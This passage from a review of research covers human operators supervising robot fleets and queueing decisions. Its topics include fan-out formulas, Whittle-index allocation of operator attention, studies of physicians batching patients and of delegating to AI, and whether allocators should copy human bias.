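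In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for ten targets. Eight people, each with 18 robots, raced one another for cash prizes. One type of robot stopped at every obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a path around the obstacles it could see. Operators often stepped in before a robot got stuck, so Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command.

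| Type of robot | Activity time | Robots active at once | Computed interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 4.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Plans a path | 14.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The last column is activity time divided by the number of active robots. All three types had the same controls, so Olsen and Wood took the similar values as support for their equation. But the average number of active robots equals the command rate times the average activity time, so the last column is the average time between commands. It measures interaction time only if the operator is busy throughout.

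A further test shows that interaction time depends on fleet size. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed, operators kept 4.4 of them active instead of 1.6, and the computed interaction effort rose from 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the rise to the work of monitoring more robots and switching between them. A prediction based only on the interaction effort measured at top speed would have given the slow robots a fan-out of about 5.4, a fifth too high.

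### Why operators manage fewer robots than the formula predicts

The basic formula assumes that the operator attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time).

In the earlier example, an average wait of 1 minute cuts the estimate from five robots to three.

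Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, came from problems the operator had not noticed, such as a drone left circling after the operator forgot to fire at its target. Much less of it came from the operator being busy with another drone.

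One version of the software flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators who used it became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected current problems. They could not effectively control even their four drones, according to the revised formula. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence against such software in general, but it shows how advice meant to help operators manage their attention can distract them.

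The revised formula is a rough correction. It adds the time a drone waits with an unnoticed problem to the interaction time, although the drone uses none of the operator's time during that wait. Waits also depend on the number of drones, so waits measured with four drones can't be used to predict performance with ten. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

Adding robots can also make a team perform worse. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which 16 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a building. They scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside after eight minutes. Average scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Operators with eight robots could have left two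 unused, but only three people did. Most sent too many robots in and couldn't get them all out in time.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time does not distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. If a robot can run alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the maximum fan-out is 10. But if the operator doesn't trust the robot to run that long and returns after 4 minutes, the fan-out is only 5. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out and that their own model, which measures the two times separately, was more accurate.

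*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments with the same result and concludes that improving the robots is not enough if operators do not adjust how often they check on them. Commanding robots in groups lets one person run more of them but makes each one harder to observe and direct.

Driverless taxis already operate with far more vehicles per person than these experiments did. Waymo's 2026 figure was one remote worker on duty for every 43 vehicles. If all the vehicles are on the road, each can take up at most 1.4 minutes of a worker's time per hour on average. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping workers within that threshold would lower the limit to about 1 minute per vehicle per hour. The ratio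 does not show how close Waymo is to this limit or whether vehicles have to wait for an answer, because both depend on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes to handle.

### An index for each robot

The operator also needs to know which robot to help next, which can't be determined from fan-out. In principle, a program could compute the best choice for every combination of robot states, but the number of combinations grows too fast. If each robot has 15 possible states, four robots have about 50,000 combinations and ten have more than 500 billion.

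Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, avoid this by treating the choice as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. The problem is restless if the options change even when nobody chooses them, as unattended robots do.

Their method gives each robot a Whittle index, which depends only on that robot's current state. The calculation applies a fixed penalty for each minute of the operator's time that the robot uses. The index is the penalty at which getting help now and going without are equally good, assuming the best decisions under the same penalty from then on. The operator goes to the robot with the highest index, or to none if no index is positive.

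Suppose robot A works for an average of 2 minutes before it gets stuck, and loses 4 units of value per minute while stuck. Robot B works for an average of 20 minutes and loses 3 units per minute while stuck. Either robot stays stuck until the operator frees it, which takes an average of 2 minutes. This example does not come from Dahiya and colleagues.

If the operator frees A every time, A is stuck half the time. At a price of 4 per minute, each stuck minute costs 4 in lost value and 4 for the operator, so the average cost is 4 per minute. Leaving A stuck forever also costs 4 per minute, so A's index is 4. B would be stuck for only 2 minutes in every 22. At a price of 30, its average cost is (3 + 30) × 2/22 = 3 per minute, the same as leaving it stuck, so its index is 30. For any stuck robot of this kind,

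index = loss per minute × neglect time / interaction time.

When both robots are stuck, the operator helps A first under the cµ rule, because A loses value faster and takes no longer to free. Under the index, the operator helps B first, because B works for 20 minutes after 2 minutes of help, while A works for only 2. If all these times vary randomly with exponential distributions and the operator can switch robots at any moment, the team loses an average of 2.60 per minute when A has priority and 2.41 when B does.

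The index does not always give the best order. If freeing either robot took only 12 seconds, B would still have the higher index, but giving priority to A would be better by about 0.2%. The index is calculated as if there were always another equally valuable use for the operator's time. When repairs are this quick, the operator is idle most of the time, and it matters more that A loses value faster while it waits.

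### When the index is justified

The method requires each robot to be indexable, meaning that as the penalty for asking for help rises, the robot stops asking in more states and never resumes in any of them. Otherwise, some states would have no single penalty at which help stops being worthwhile.

Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee indexability and can be checked one robot at a time. The conditions always hold if the operator responds to a fault by driving the robot to its next waypoint, with the same chance of success whether or not the robot is stuck. If the operator can only reset the robot to where it was, the conditions hold when faults are infrequent enough and resets succeed often enough. In one example, the conditions require at least a 14.6% chance of a successful reset in each time step.

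These conditions are stricter than necessary. In 1,000 randomly generated cases with the discount factor closest to 1 (0.99, which gives future costs almost full weight), 940 were indexable but only 452 met the conditions.

Even when every robot is indexable, the method is guaranteed to be best only for an easier problem, in which the limit on operators' time has to hold on average rather than at every moment. It also assumes that the robots don't affect one another and that the allocator knows how likely each one is to succeed, get stuck or recover.

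Dahiya and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots driving through a city. With up to four robots and two operators, its results were within 13% of the best possible. In larger fleets, it did better than any of the practical alternatives they tried. The worst alternative helped only robots that were already stuck, choosing at random when there were more of them than operators. The index method can send an operator to a moving robot before it gets stuck. Once the indices are known, choosing among nine robots for three operators took under two millionths of a second, while a method that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

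All the operators were simulated. They switched between robots instantly and noticed everything, so the simulation omits the delays that Olsen and Wood, and Cummings and Mitchell, found in human operators. Adding a penalty for switching would favour staying with the current robot, and each robot's index would then depend on which robot the operator was already attending to.

### Learning which robot the operator would choose

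The index requires probabilities and costs that a designer may not have. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) instead learn to score each robot's state from the operator's choices. They observe the operator running a few robots, while the operator can still keep track of them all, and then apply the learned scoring to a larger fleet.

The model assumes that the operator's chance of choosing a robot with score s is proportional to e^s. If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the operator chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A neural network adjusts the scores to best fit the observed choices.

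The model compares the robots available at the same moment, because an operator who ignores a robot may have wanted to help it but found another more urgent. Swamy and colleagues compared it with a simpler model that treated every robot the operator hadn't chosen as not needing help. They used a simulated operator whose true scores they knew. After learning from four robots, the first model picked the robot with the highest true score 79% of the time in a fleet of 12, compared with 32% for the simpler model.

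Twelve people then took part in a user study based on a video game, in which robots had to cross three rooms while avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. Each participant first trained a robot by correcting its actions, then ran four copies of it while the program recorded which ones they chose to control. Finally, they ran 12 robots both with and without assistance, in an order that varied between participants. They chose which robot to control unless they had assistance, in which case the program switched them every 15 time steps to the robot with the highest learned score.

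The teams scored significantly higher with assistance. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that the robots were easy to guide rose from 2.9 to 4.5, and their agreement that they had succeeded rose from 2.3 to 3.9. After participants saw their scores, their ratings of success were 2.9 without assistance and 3.3 with it, and the difference was no longer significant. The learned scores also differed sensibly between people. For example, one participant's robots tended to fail near the goal, and the model predicted that the participant would take over there.

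The study compares the learned rule only with unaided choice, so some of the improvement might have come from regular switching or from not having to watch 12 screens. A condition with random switching or a simple fixed rule would have shown how much they contributed. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method can at best match the judgement the operator shows with a small fleet, and that operators may change their priorities as the fleet grows.

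### Experiments on directing an operator's attention

The program in that study chose which robot the operator controlled. In a pilot test by Swamy and colleagues, the program only highlighted a suggested robot and the operator made the choice, but participants tended to find this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

The search experiments by Lewis and colleagues give less support for taking the choice away, because an imposed order of repairs did no better than free choice. In their first experiment, failed robots went unattended for an average total of 933 seconds per session when operators could see every alarm and choose among them, 1,120 seconds when they were shown one alarm at a time, and 1,210 seconds when they had no alarms and had to spot failed robots on the map and in small camera pictures. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling operators which robots had failed,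 and much of that benefit was lost when an order was imposed.

Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra (2012) interpret what appears to be the second of these experiments more favourably in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*. They conclude that a system can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because showing the quickest repair first was statistically indistinguishable from the best condition on every measure except missed victims. This is weaker evidence for scheduling than beating free choice would have been.

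Crandall and colleagues used a detailed simulation of their robot team to calculate which robot the operator should help at each stage of a mission. They assumed that the order of help doesn't affect how long the operator takes to help each robot or switch between robots. After a second study with people, they concluded that such a system should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation can make its predictions wrong.

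### When the operator can teach the robot

An operator's help can also teach a robot. Teaching usually takes longer than doing the task, but it can reduce later requests for help.

*Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, 2022) gives the allocator three choices for each task: let the robot try, have a person do it, or have a person do it as a demonstration that teaches the robot. In one simulation, an attempt by the robot costs 10, plus 100 if it fails and a person has to step in. Having a person do the task costs 100, and a demonstration costs 200.

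Suppose a demonstration gives the robot a 90% chance of success on similar tasks. Each similar task then has an expected cost of 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 instead of 100, a saving of 80. The demonstration costs 100 more than having the person do the task, so it reduces the total cost if at least two similar tasks follow. An allocator that evaluates one task at a time would never select it.

The allocator also has to predict which later tasks a new skill will cover. Vats and colleagues train a neural network to do this in simulation, where robots can easily practise many tasks. A standard optimisation program then plans the whole sequence of tasks, which took well under a second in their experiments. They compared this method with three others on 20 tasks of inserting a block into a slot. One never taught the robot, and the other two never handed over a task without teaching. The new method had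 the lowest total cost when the robot started with few skills. Once the robot had eight skills, it could do most of the tasks alone, and the new method did about as well as the one that never taught.

The plan depends on knowing the tasks in advance, as a factory might when it receives its orders each morning. In a search, nobody knows which obstacles the robots will meet, so the value of a demonstration is harder to predict. Vats and colleagues also assume that a person is always free to help. If other robots are waiting, a long demonstration delays them, so larger future savings are needed to justify it.

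Teaching robots may also take more examples than an operator can give during ordinary work. Swamy and colleagues retrained their robots on the actions participants took while running the fleet of 12. Robots trained on actions from the assisted sessions did only slightly better than those trained on the unassisted ones, and the difference was not significant.

People also improve with practice, which can lower the service cost. In *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies*, Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) had 20 people assemble six Lego kits five times each and found that average assembly times fell along an exponential curve. Their scheduling program sometimes gives people tasks they haven't tried, even if someone else is currently faster, to find out how quickly they learn. In an experiment with 90 people, schedules that encouraged this exploration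 made teams more efficient and helped people and robots work together more smoothly.

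## How people behave when they run the queue or delegate

In many workplaces, the people who do the work, rather than a program, decide which items to take, how long to spend on each, and when to pass one on. Laboratory experiments can compare these decisions with the best possible policy, because the experimenter sets the arrivals, the service times and the pay. Field records rarely allow that comparison, but they cover real work and far more decisions.

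### Claiming patients in emergency departments

In many American emergency departments, physicians choose their own patients from a screen that lists everyone waiting in a treatment room. A physician claims a patient with one click, and the patient then waits for that physician. In *One at a Time?*, Hathaway, Kagan and Jones (2026) studied batching, or claiming several patients at once. They used records of 1.44 million visits to five departments between 2013 and 2022, and counted patients as batched if the same physician claimed them within five minutes of each other.

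When at least two patients were waiting, the median physician batched 29% of the time, and individual rates ranged from 4% to 65%. Physicians batched more when more patients were waiting and less when they already had several patients of their own. Batched patients stayed about 9% to 12% longer than similar patients whom the same physician claimed one at a time. At one hospital, a batch of two added almost 9 minutes to the average stay. If the first patient's stay is no longer than usual, the second's is almost 18 minutes longer.

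Batching causes delay because treatment times are unpredictable. Suppose two free physicians face three patients, and treatment times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 15 minutes. If one physician claims two patients, the second of them waits an average of 15 minutes. If each physician claims one, the third patient goes to whichever physician finishes first, after an average of 7.5 minutes. Hathaway and colleagues don't give this example, but they prove that in their model, physicians treat the most patients, and patients have the shortest stays, when every physician claims one patient at a time. A physician who is paid per patient can still gain from batching, because a colleague may take any patient left on the screen.

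To find out whether pay explains batching, or claiming two patients at once, Hathaway and colleagues had 203 healthcare workers play a physician in a simulated department with four rooms and a computerised colleague that always claimed one patient at a time. After a practice round, each participant committed to either batching whenever possible or claiming one patient at a time. Batching raised the expected bonus by about 15% for participants paid for their own patients, while claiming one at a time raised it by about as much for those paid for the whole department's results. A second experiment tested 73 emergency physicians under group pay.

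| What the bonus depended on | Healthcare workers who batched | Emergency physicians who batched |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own patients | 94% | not tested |
| Both physicians' patients | 94% | 73% |
| Both physicians' patients, with a warning about the idle colleague | 77% | 56% |
| All patients' total time in the department | 92% | not tested |

The warning was one sentence telling participants that their colleague could be idle while they treated their two patients. It reduced batching by 17 percentage points in both groups, although the difference among the physicians fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

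Hathaway and colleagues call this behaviour the personal productivity bias, a preference for the strategy that keeps a person busy even when it lowers their own pay. The participants' explanations suggest that many of them wrongly believed batching would get more patients treated. Of the healthcare workers who batched when it lowered their pay, 60% said they wanted to get more patients treated, and only 16% mentioned staying busy. Among the physicians who explained their choice, 31% mentioned treating more patients, 38% staying busy and 16% habit. Information could correct this false belief, but it would do less to change a dislike of being idle.

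The healthcare workers' bonuses averaged $3.96, so the mistake of batching also cost them little, about 50 to 60 cents. During practice, when they chose patient by patient, they batched 58% to 75% of the time. This was less often than their later commitments suggest, although the rate rose as they practiced. The physicians had no practice round, so their lower rates might come from the shorter task rather than their experience.

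The model also omits that emergency physicians usually look after several patients at once and can examine one while another waits for test results. The hospital records show that batched patients stayed longer, but they can't show whether batching reduced the number of patients each department treated.

Hathaway and colleagues suggest changing the screen so that physicians normally claim one patient at a time, or so that it warns them when a colleague would be left without work. Either change could help any team of operators who share a pool of requests from machines.

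### When each transfer has a price

A gatekeeper is a front-line worker who either solves a customer's problem or transfers the customer to an expert. In *The Gatekeeper’s Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021), 273 online workers served simulated customers for a limited time. The first attempt at each problem took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of success. If it failed, the worker could make a second attempt, which always succeeded, or transfer the customer and start on the next one. Workers earned 100 points for each problem they solved, and some lost 10 points for each transfer.

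The best policy earns the most points per unit of time. Suppose a second attempt takes 25 units and transfers are free. Always transferring earns 50 points per 10 units, or 5 per unit, while never transferring earns 100 points per 22.5 units, or about 4.4 per unit. Transferring is 12.5% better. If each transfer loses 10 points and a second attempt takes 30 units, always transferring earns 4.5 points per unit and never transferring earns 4, so transferring is again 12.5% better.

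Workers transferred 65% of the unsolved problems in the first case and 55% in the second. Across all conditions, Hathaway and colleagues estimate that the transfer cost reduced transfers by 14 percentage points more than the lost points justified. The effect was smaller when mistakes were expensive. When transferring was about 25% better, workers transferred 68% of problems without the cost and 66% with it. Hathaway and colleagues think that workers who found the calculation difficult used the visible penalty as a shortcut.

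A bank's call centre introduced a similar penalty in 2018. According to Hathaway (2022), an agent could earn up to 100 points per call towards a monthly score, and lost 20 for transferring the call. For calls about access to online banking, the median agent's transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months. The managers had hoped to reduce the differences between agents, but transfer rates did not fall much among the roughly 15% of agents who transferred most. The bank had no comparison group, and nobody knows what the best transfer rate would have been, so we can't tell from its data whether the agents overreacted.

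A toll on requests may therefore work less well on people than on robots. A person who faces the toll may refer too few items, especially when the choice is close.

### Testing and admitting patients

Someone making a diagnosis can order another test or decide with what they already know. A test improves accuracy, but other cases build up in the meantime, so the best policy tests less as the queue grows. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2022), people adjusted too little to the queue. They stopped testing too soon when few cases were waiting and too late when many were. As a result, they were less accurate and had higher congestion costs than under the best policy.

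A person who always uses the same estimate of the harm from delay can test too little when the queue is empty and too much when it is long. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay from a test does 2 units of harm when nobody is waiting and 10 when the queue is long, but the person always assumes 6. They will skip a test with 4 units of benefit when the queue is empty and order one with 8 units of benefit when it is long.

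Admission to a hospital unit poses a similar problem, because a free bed may be worth keeping for someone who needs it more. Suppose one bed is left, and it would give a moderately ill patient a benefit of 3 and a critically ill patient a benefit of 10. If there is a 40% chance that a critically ill patient will arrive while the bed is occupied, keeping it free has an expected benefit of 4, so the unit should refuse the moderately ill patient. With several beds free, it should admit that patient.

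Kim, Tong and Peden (2020), in *Admission Control Biases in Hospital Unit Capacity Management*, had physicians and online workers run a simulated unit. When physicians had to take a small extra step, such as typing a password, to see how many beds were occupied, they made most decisions without looking. If admissions were also more noticeable than discharges, they underestimated the number of free beds and left more beds empty. Random mistakes also made the unit too full in some settings and too empty in others, depending on whether there were more chances to wrongly admit patients or to wrongly reject them.

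According to the literature review in *One at a Time?*, the admission study found too few admissions when occupancy was visible, and the testing study found too much testing when the queue was short. The abstracts of the two papers report the reverse.

Uncertainty about the diagnosis can also make people hold back too many beds. *Admission Control Bias and Path-Dependent Feedback Under Diagnosis Uncertainty* (Kim and Tong, 2024) attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from a diagnosis and adjust it too little. Feedback only on admitted patients may not correct the bias, because people never find out which rejected patients needed a bed. The paper's experiments support giving feedback on rejected patients too. Lykouris and Weng's classifier similarly got no feedback on the videos it never sent for review.

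Bias in admissions is harder to identify in real hospitals. *ICU Admission Control*, a study of more than 190,000 hospitalisations in 15 hospitals, explains that intensive-care units had no systematic admission criteria, largely because nobody had properly measured how much admission helps patients. The study estimates the harm of refusing admission, which corresponds to the error cost L. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether a unit that refuses patients while it has empty beds is turning away too many or sensibly keeping room for more urgent ones.

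### Choosing the order of work

Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who could take cases out of the order the system listed. The radiologists tended to group similar cases and to move up those they expected to finish quickly. Both habits made them less productive, especially taking the quickest cases first. Grouping similar cases increased productivity when the groups arose by chance, but not when radiologists grouped the cases themselves.

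The likely reason is that looking through a list and choosing from it takes time. The cµ rule, which favours short items when waiting costs are equal, assumes that choosing takes no time. The rule is also meant to reduce waiting, whereas Ibanez and colleagues measured how fast the radiologists worked. Their finding is therefore compatible with the rule, and it suggests letting a program do the sorting.

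This conflicts with the robot-search experiments by Lewis and colleagues, in which operators did no better when the system chose their next repair. The type of work may explain the difference, since a radiologist can usually judge a case without remembering the previous one, whereas each imposed repair interrupted the robot operators' search for victims.

KC, Staats and colleagues (2020), in *Task Selection and Workload*, studied six years of records from an emergency department and found that physicians increasingly chose easier patients as their workload rose. This increased the number of patients they saw per shift but lowered their productivity when adjusted for case difficulty. Physicians who took more easy cases also improved less with experience. In a laboratory version of the study, people also chose easier tasks under a higher workload, partly because they were tired and partly because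 finishing a task gave them a sense of progress.

The habit of picking easy items first when busy could waste much of a person's time in a queue of referrals from a machine. If the items that people find easy are also easy for the machine, the person would start with the items where their help is worth least and leave the machine's least reliable answers until last.

### Effort in shared queues

When several people serve one line, each can slow down and leave more work to the others. Rosokha and Wei (2020), in *Cooperation in Queueing Systems*, model this as a repeated game in which each worker chooses how hard to work. High effort gives the best result for the group, but each worker gains in the short term by working less. Rosokha and Wei prove that workers can sustain high effort if they expect to work together for long enough. Hiding the length of the line may even help.

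*Essays in Managerial Economics* describes a corresponding laboratory experiment in which people who could see the line cooperated when it was long and slacked off when it was short. Cooperation was hard to achieve when they could not see it. The theory predicts only that hiding the line can help if workers are patient enough, so these results do not refute it, but they are a reason not to rely on it.

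*Humans Are Not Machines* (Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha, 2018) also found that people worked more slowly when they shared a queue than when each had their own, and more slowly when they could not easily see the queue's length. In a field study, Song and colleagues (2015) found that emergency patients stayed longer when physicians drew from a common pool, and suggested that physicians felt less responsible for those patients. These results weaken the usual argument for sharing a queue, which is that no worker is idle while an item waits, because it assumes that people work equally fast in both arrangements.

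### How the biases change with queue length and cost

Unlike the people in the testing experiments, gatekeepers responded to the queue about as strongly as they should. In a second experiment, Hathaway, Kagan and Dada had 121 people serve customers and randomly varied whether another customer was waiting. When a second attempt took 30 units of time, the best policy was to transfer only if someone was waiting. Participants transferred 65% of unsolved problems when someone was waiting and 40% when nobody was. They made many mistakes, but how much each choice was worth could explain these, and the state of the queue had no further effect.

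In the gatekeeper experiment, the chance that another customer was waiting was one half whatever the participant did, whereas in the testing experiment each extra test allowed more cases to build up. People may therefore judge the current length of a queue fairly well but neglect how their own choices lengthen it. This would also fit the emergency-department results, in which participants overlooked the effect of batching on a colleague. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving people the same task twice, once with a fixed chance of finding a queue and once with a queue that depended on their decisions.

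| Behaviour | Effect of a longer queue or higher workload | Effect of costs or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming several patients | More common when more patients wait | Almost unchanged when pay made it costly |
| Transferring too few customers | No separate bias | Appears when transfers have a price, and shrinks when mistakes cost more |
| Testing | Changes from too little to too much | Not compared |
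| Choosing easy cases | More common | Not compared |
| Slacking in a shared queue | Less common if workers can see the queue | Depends on how long workers expect to work together |

The length of a line can also matter to the people in it, apart from how long they wait. *Experienced and Prospective Wait in Queues*, based on 1,163 people and 31 versions of a queue, found that the cost people assigned to finishing a queue was not proportional to the waiting time. People may dislike a long, fast line more than its wait justifies. A service cost that reflects how people feel about waiting may therefore need to include the number of people ahead as well as the expected minutes.

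The order in which a queue is served also affects people's choices. In *An Experiment on Behavior in Queues*, Baccara, Lee and colleagues found that people chose almost rationally when the first to arrive was served first, but were too selective about what to accept when the latest to arrive was served first.

### Delegating to AI

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, used paid online experiments to study how customers choose between a chatbot and a human agent. People used the chatbot more when it performed better, but still less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. A major reason was that they disliked starting with a service that might fail and pass them on to someone else.

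Suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes and solves 60% of problems, and a human agent takes 10 minutes and solves all of them. Starting with the chatbot takes 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes on average, compared with 10 for going straight to the agent. The chatbot saves 8 minutes if it works and wastes 2 if it fails. With these figures, a convex regret function would make the chatbot even more attractive than expected time does, because it gives extra weight to the larger difference, which is the saving. A general reluctance to use chatbots in such cases would be evidence against the convex regret model.

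*Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, a study in *Management Science*, examines the effect of loss aversion on people's willingness to delegate decisions. In theory, the effect depends on who handles the items by default. Suppose a person is right on 70% of items and an AI on 80%, and the AI would correct the person's mistakes on 20% of items but introduce new ones on 10%. If the person handles the items by default, the corrections are gains and the new mistakes are losses. Someone who weighs losses more than twice as heavily as gains would refuse to delegate, even though the AI is more accurate. If the AI handles the items by default, taking them back would bring twice as many losses as gains, so the same person would leave them with the AI.

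In the gatekeeper experiment, more loss-averse people transferred somewhat less when a transfer cost points. The correlation was weak (−0.22) and not significant at the 5% level. The transfer cost still had an unexplained effect after Hathaway, Kagan and Dada controlled for loss aversion.

Someone who is willing to delegate still has to know which items to hand over. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared delegation from AI to people and from people to AI in an image-classification task. The AI alone was more accurate than the people alone. When the AI passed some images to people, the team did better than the AI alone, even when the people were not very good at the task. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they did not benefit. Fügener and colleagues found that people tried to follow a sensible strategy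 but could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong, and that distrust of the AI was not the cause.

Delegation could help much more if people knew which items they would get wrong. Suppose again that the person is right on 70% of items and the AI on 80%, with independent mistakes. If the person delegated exactly the 30% they would get wrong, the team would be right on 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% of items. If they delegated a random 30%, the team would be right on only 73%. No one can identify their own mistakes perfectly, but the benefit of delegating depends heavily on how well the person can estimate their own accuracy on each item.

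These results favour letting the machine choose when it and the person see the same image. But a gatekeeper who talks to a customer may notice things that a program can't. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a theoretical paper, argues that the employer can't verify these impressions, so it can't write a contract that fully rewards gatekeepers for using them well. Letting a program decide removes the resulting distortions but also loses the information, so it is better only when the distortions do more harm than the information is worth.

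## Whether the allocator should copy human bias

An allocator can treat human bias in three ways. Under a copying policy, it chooses items using the person's own decision model, including the bias. Under a prediction policy, it predicts the person's biased choices and accounts for them while optimizing the team's stated objective. Under a correction policy, it removes the bias from the person's answers to infer what they value, then applies the expected-value rule to those values.

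The two rules can assign the same item differently. Suppose p = 0.9, L = 30 and asking the person costs x = 5. The machine's expected loss is 3, so the expected-value rule leaves the item with the machine. Under the squared regret function used earlier, help on this item is worth up to 7.5, so the regret rule sends it to the person. Copying human bias therefore costs 2 more on average but removes a 10% chance of losing 30.

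### Copying the person's decision model

Jiang and Wang argue for copying human bias partly on grounds of responsibility. The operator supervises the robots, they say, so robots that take over the management should decide much as the operator would. But someone responsible for the results also has a reason to want better decisions than their own, just as a person who hires an investment manager doesn't ask the manager to repeat their mistakes.

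The extra cost becomes harder to defend over many items. For 100 items like this one, the person costs 500 in total and the machine costs 300 on average. If the machine's errors are independent, its total exceeds 500 only about 2% of the time, so even a regret-averse supervisor might choose the machine. If the supervisor must assign all the items to either the person or the machine, and applies the squared regret function to the total cost, the person is the better choice for one or two items and the machine for three or more. These figures are not Jiang and Wang's.

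Judging each choice by itself in this way is called narrow bracketing. Azaria, Kraus and Richardson, in *A System for Advice Provision in Multiple Prospect Selection Problems*, tested advice designed to overcome it. Each of 202 online participants made five choices between a sure payment of a few cents and a gamble. Some received advice to take whichever option paid more on average. Others received advice from a program that applied prospect theory to all five choices together. Participants followed the prospect-theory advice 76.5% of the time and the expected-value advice 70.8%. Those who received the prospect-theory advice were also happier with their results and decisions.

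This is evidence that people like advice that matches their attitude to risk. But the program copied that attitude and corrected the narrow bracketing. Azaria and colleagues did not test advice that copied both the attitude and the bracketing. An allocator copies both when it applies a regret function to one item at a time.

Jiang and Wang also argue that emotion can make people wiser, for example when fear of regret leads them to buy insurance. Insurance makes most sense against a loss the buyer could not absorb, such as losing a house. By contrast, a team that makes 1,000 decisions with an error cost of 30 faces many small risks that largely average out.

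Like Wang in 2015, Jiang and Wang rely on the finding that teams with a shared mental model perform better, citing Mathieu and colleagues (2000). They add that the robots must adapt because forcing people to think mechanically would be neither feasible nor moral.

A shared model presumably helps because each team member can tell what the others will do and what they need. The operator therefore has to be able to predict the allocator's choices, but doesn't have to agree with them. An operator can learn the expected-value rule in a minute and then predict every request from p, L and x. A regret model with five fitted parameters could be harder to predict, even for the person it copies, since Jiang and Wang's students often changed their answers when they saw a problem again. In the search simulation, the operator also has little to coordinate, because a program chooses the next camera. Shared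 models should matter more when operators decide for themselves when to check on a robot.

Copying human bias also makes the allocation depend on who is on duty. An allocator that copied an operator with a concave regret function would leave the item with the machine. A change of shift could therefore change how carefully the team checks an unchanged cell.

Copying prospect theory could also make the allocation depend on who had the item first. *Preferences and Utility*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes two people who are indifferent between a job with more pay and a job with more holiday, and toss a coin for them. If the company then offers each person $500 to swap, utility theory predicts that they will accept. Prospect theory predicts that they will refuse, because each now sees giving up their own job's advantage as a loss. The textbook says that prospect theory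 predicts people's behavior better, but that this doesn't make it the best theory for an artificial agent.

Jiang and Wang's other main argument is that copying human bias spares tired operators work that would gain little. The expected-value rule does this too, because it refers fewer decisions as fatigue raises x. Copying saves more effort than the rule when x is high, but in the milder simulation it almost tripled a fresh operator's work, which would tire a real operator sooner. If tired operators mind the work more than x reflects, the designer can raise x.

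None of Jiang and Wang's studies, including *Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search*, tested these reasons on working operators. The grant that funded the work called for experiments with a person in the loop, according to its abstract on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. A direct test of acceptance would have operators work under each rule without knowing which was in use. Researchers could then count how often operators overrode the allocator, ask which rule they preferred, and compare the teams' results.

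Another problem is that the question in the 2018 survey included the word "economically", to focus students on the costs and probabilities. A student who picked the option with the higher average cost may have made a mistake, and might not want a robot to repeat it.

### Predicting the person's choices

Kwon and colleagues had their robots use a prospect-theory model only to predict what a person would do. They compared it with a "noisily rational" model, in which a person's chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(θr), where r is the action's expected reward and θ measures how consistently the person picks the better action. This model allows for random mistakes but never predicts that most people will choose the worse of two options. The prospect-theory model can predict this because it replaces r with the value the person perceives.

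In the first study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people chose to stop. Only the prospect-theory model predicted this. When the chance was 95%, stopping was better, and the two models predicted people's choices equally well. In other questions, one option was far better than the other, and people chose it 93% of the time. A model of bias therefore seems to matter most when the options are close in value.

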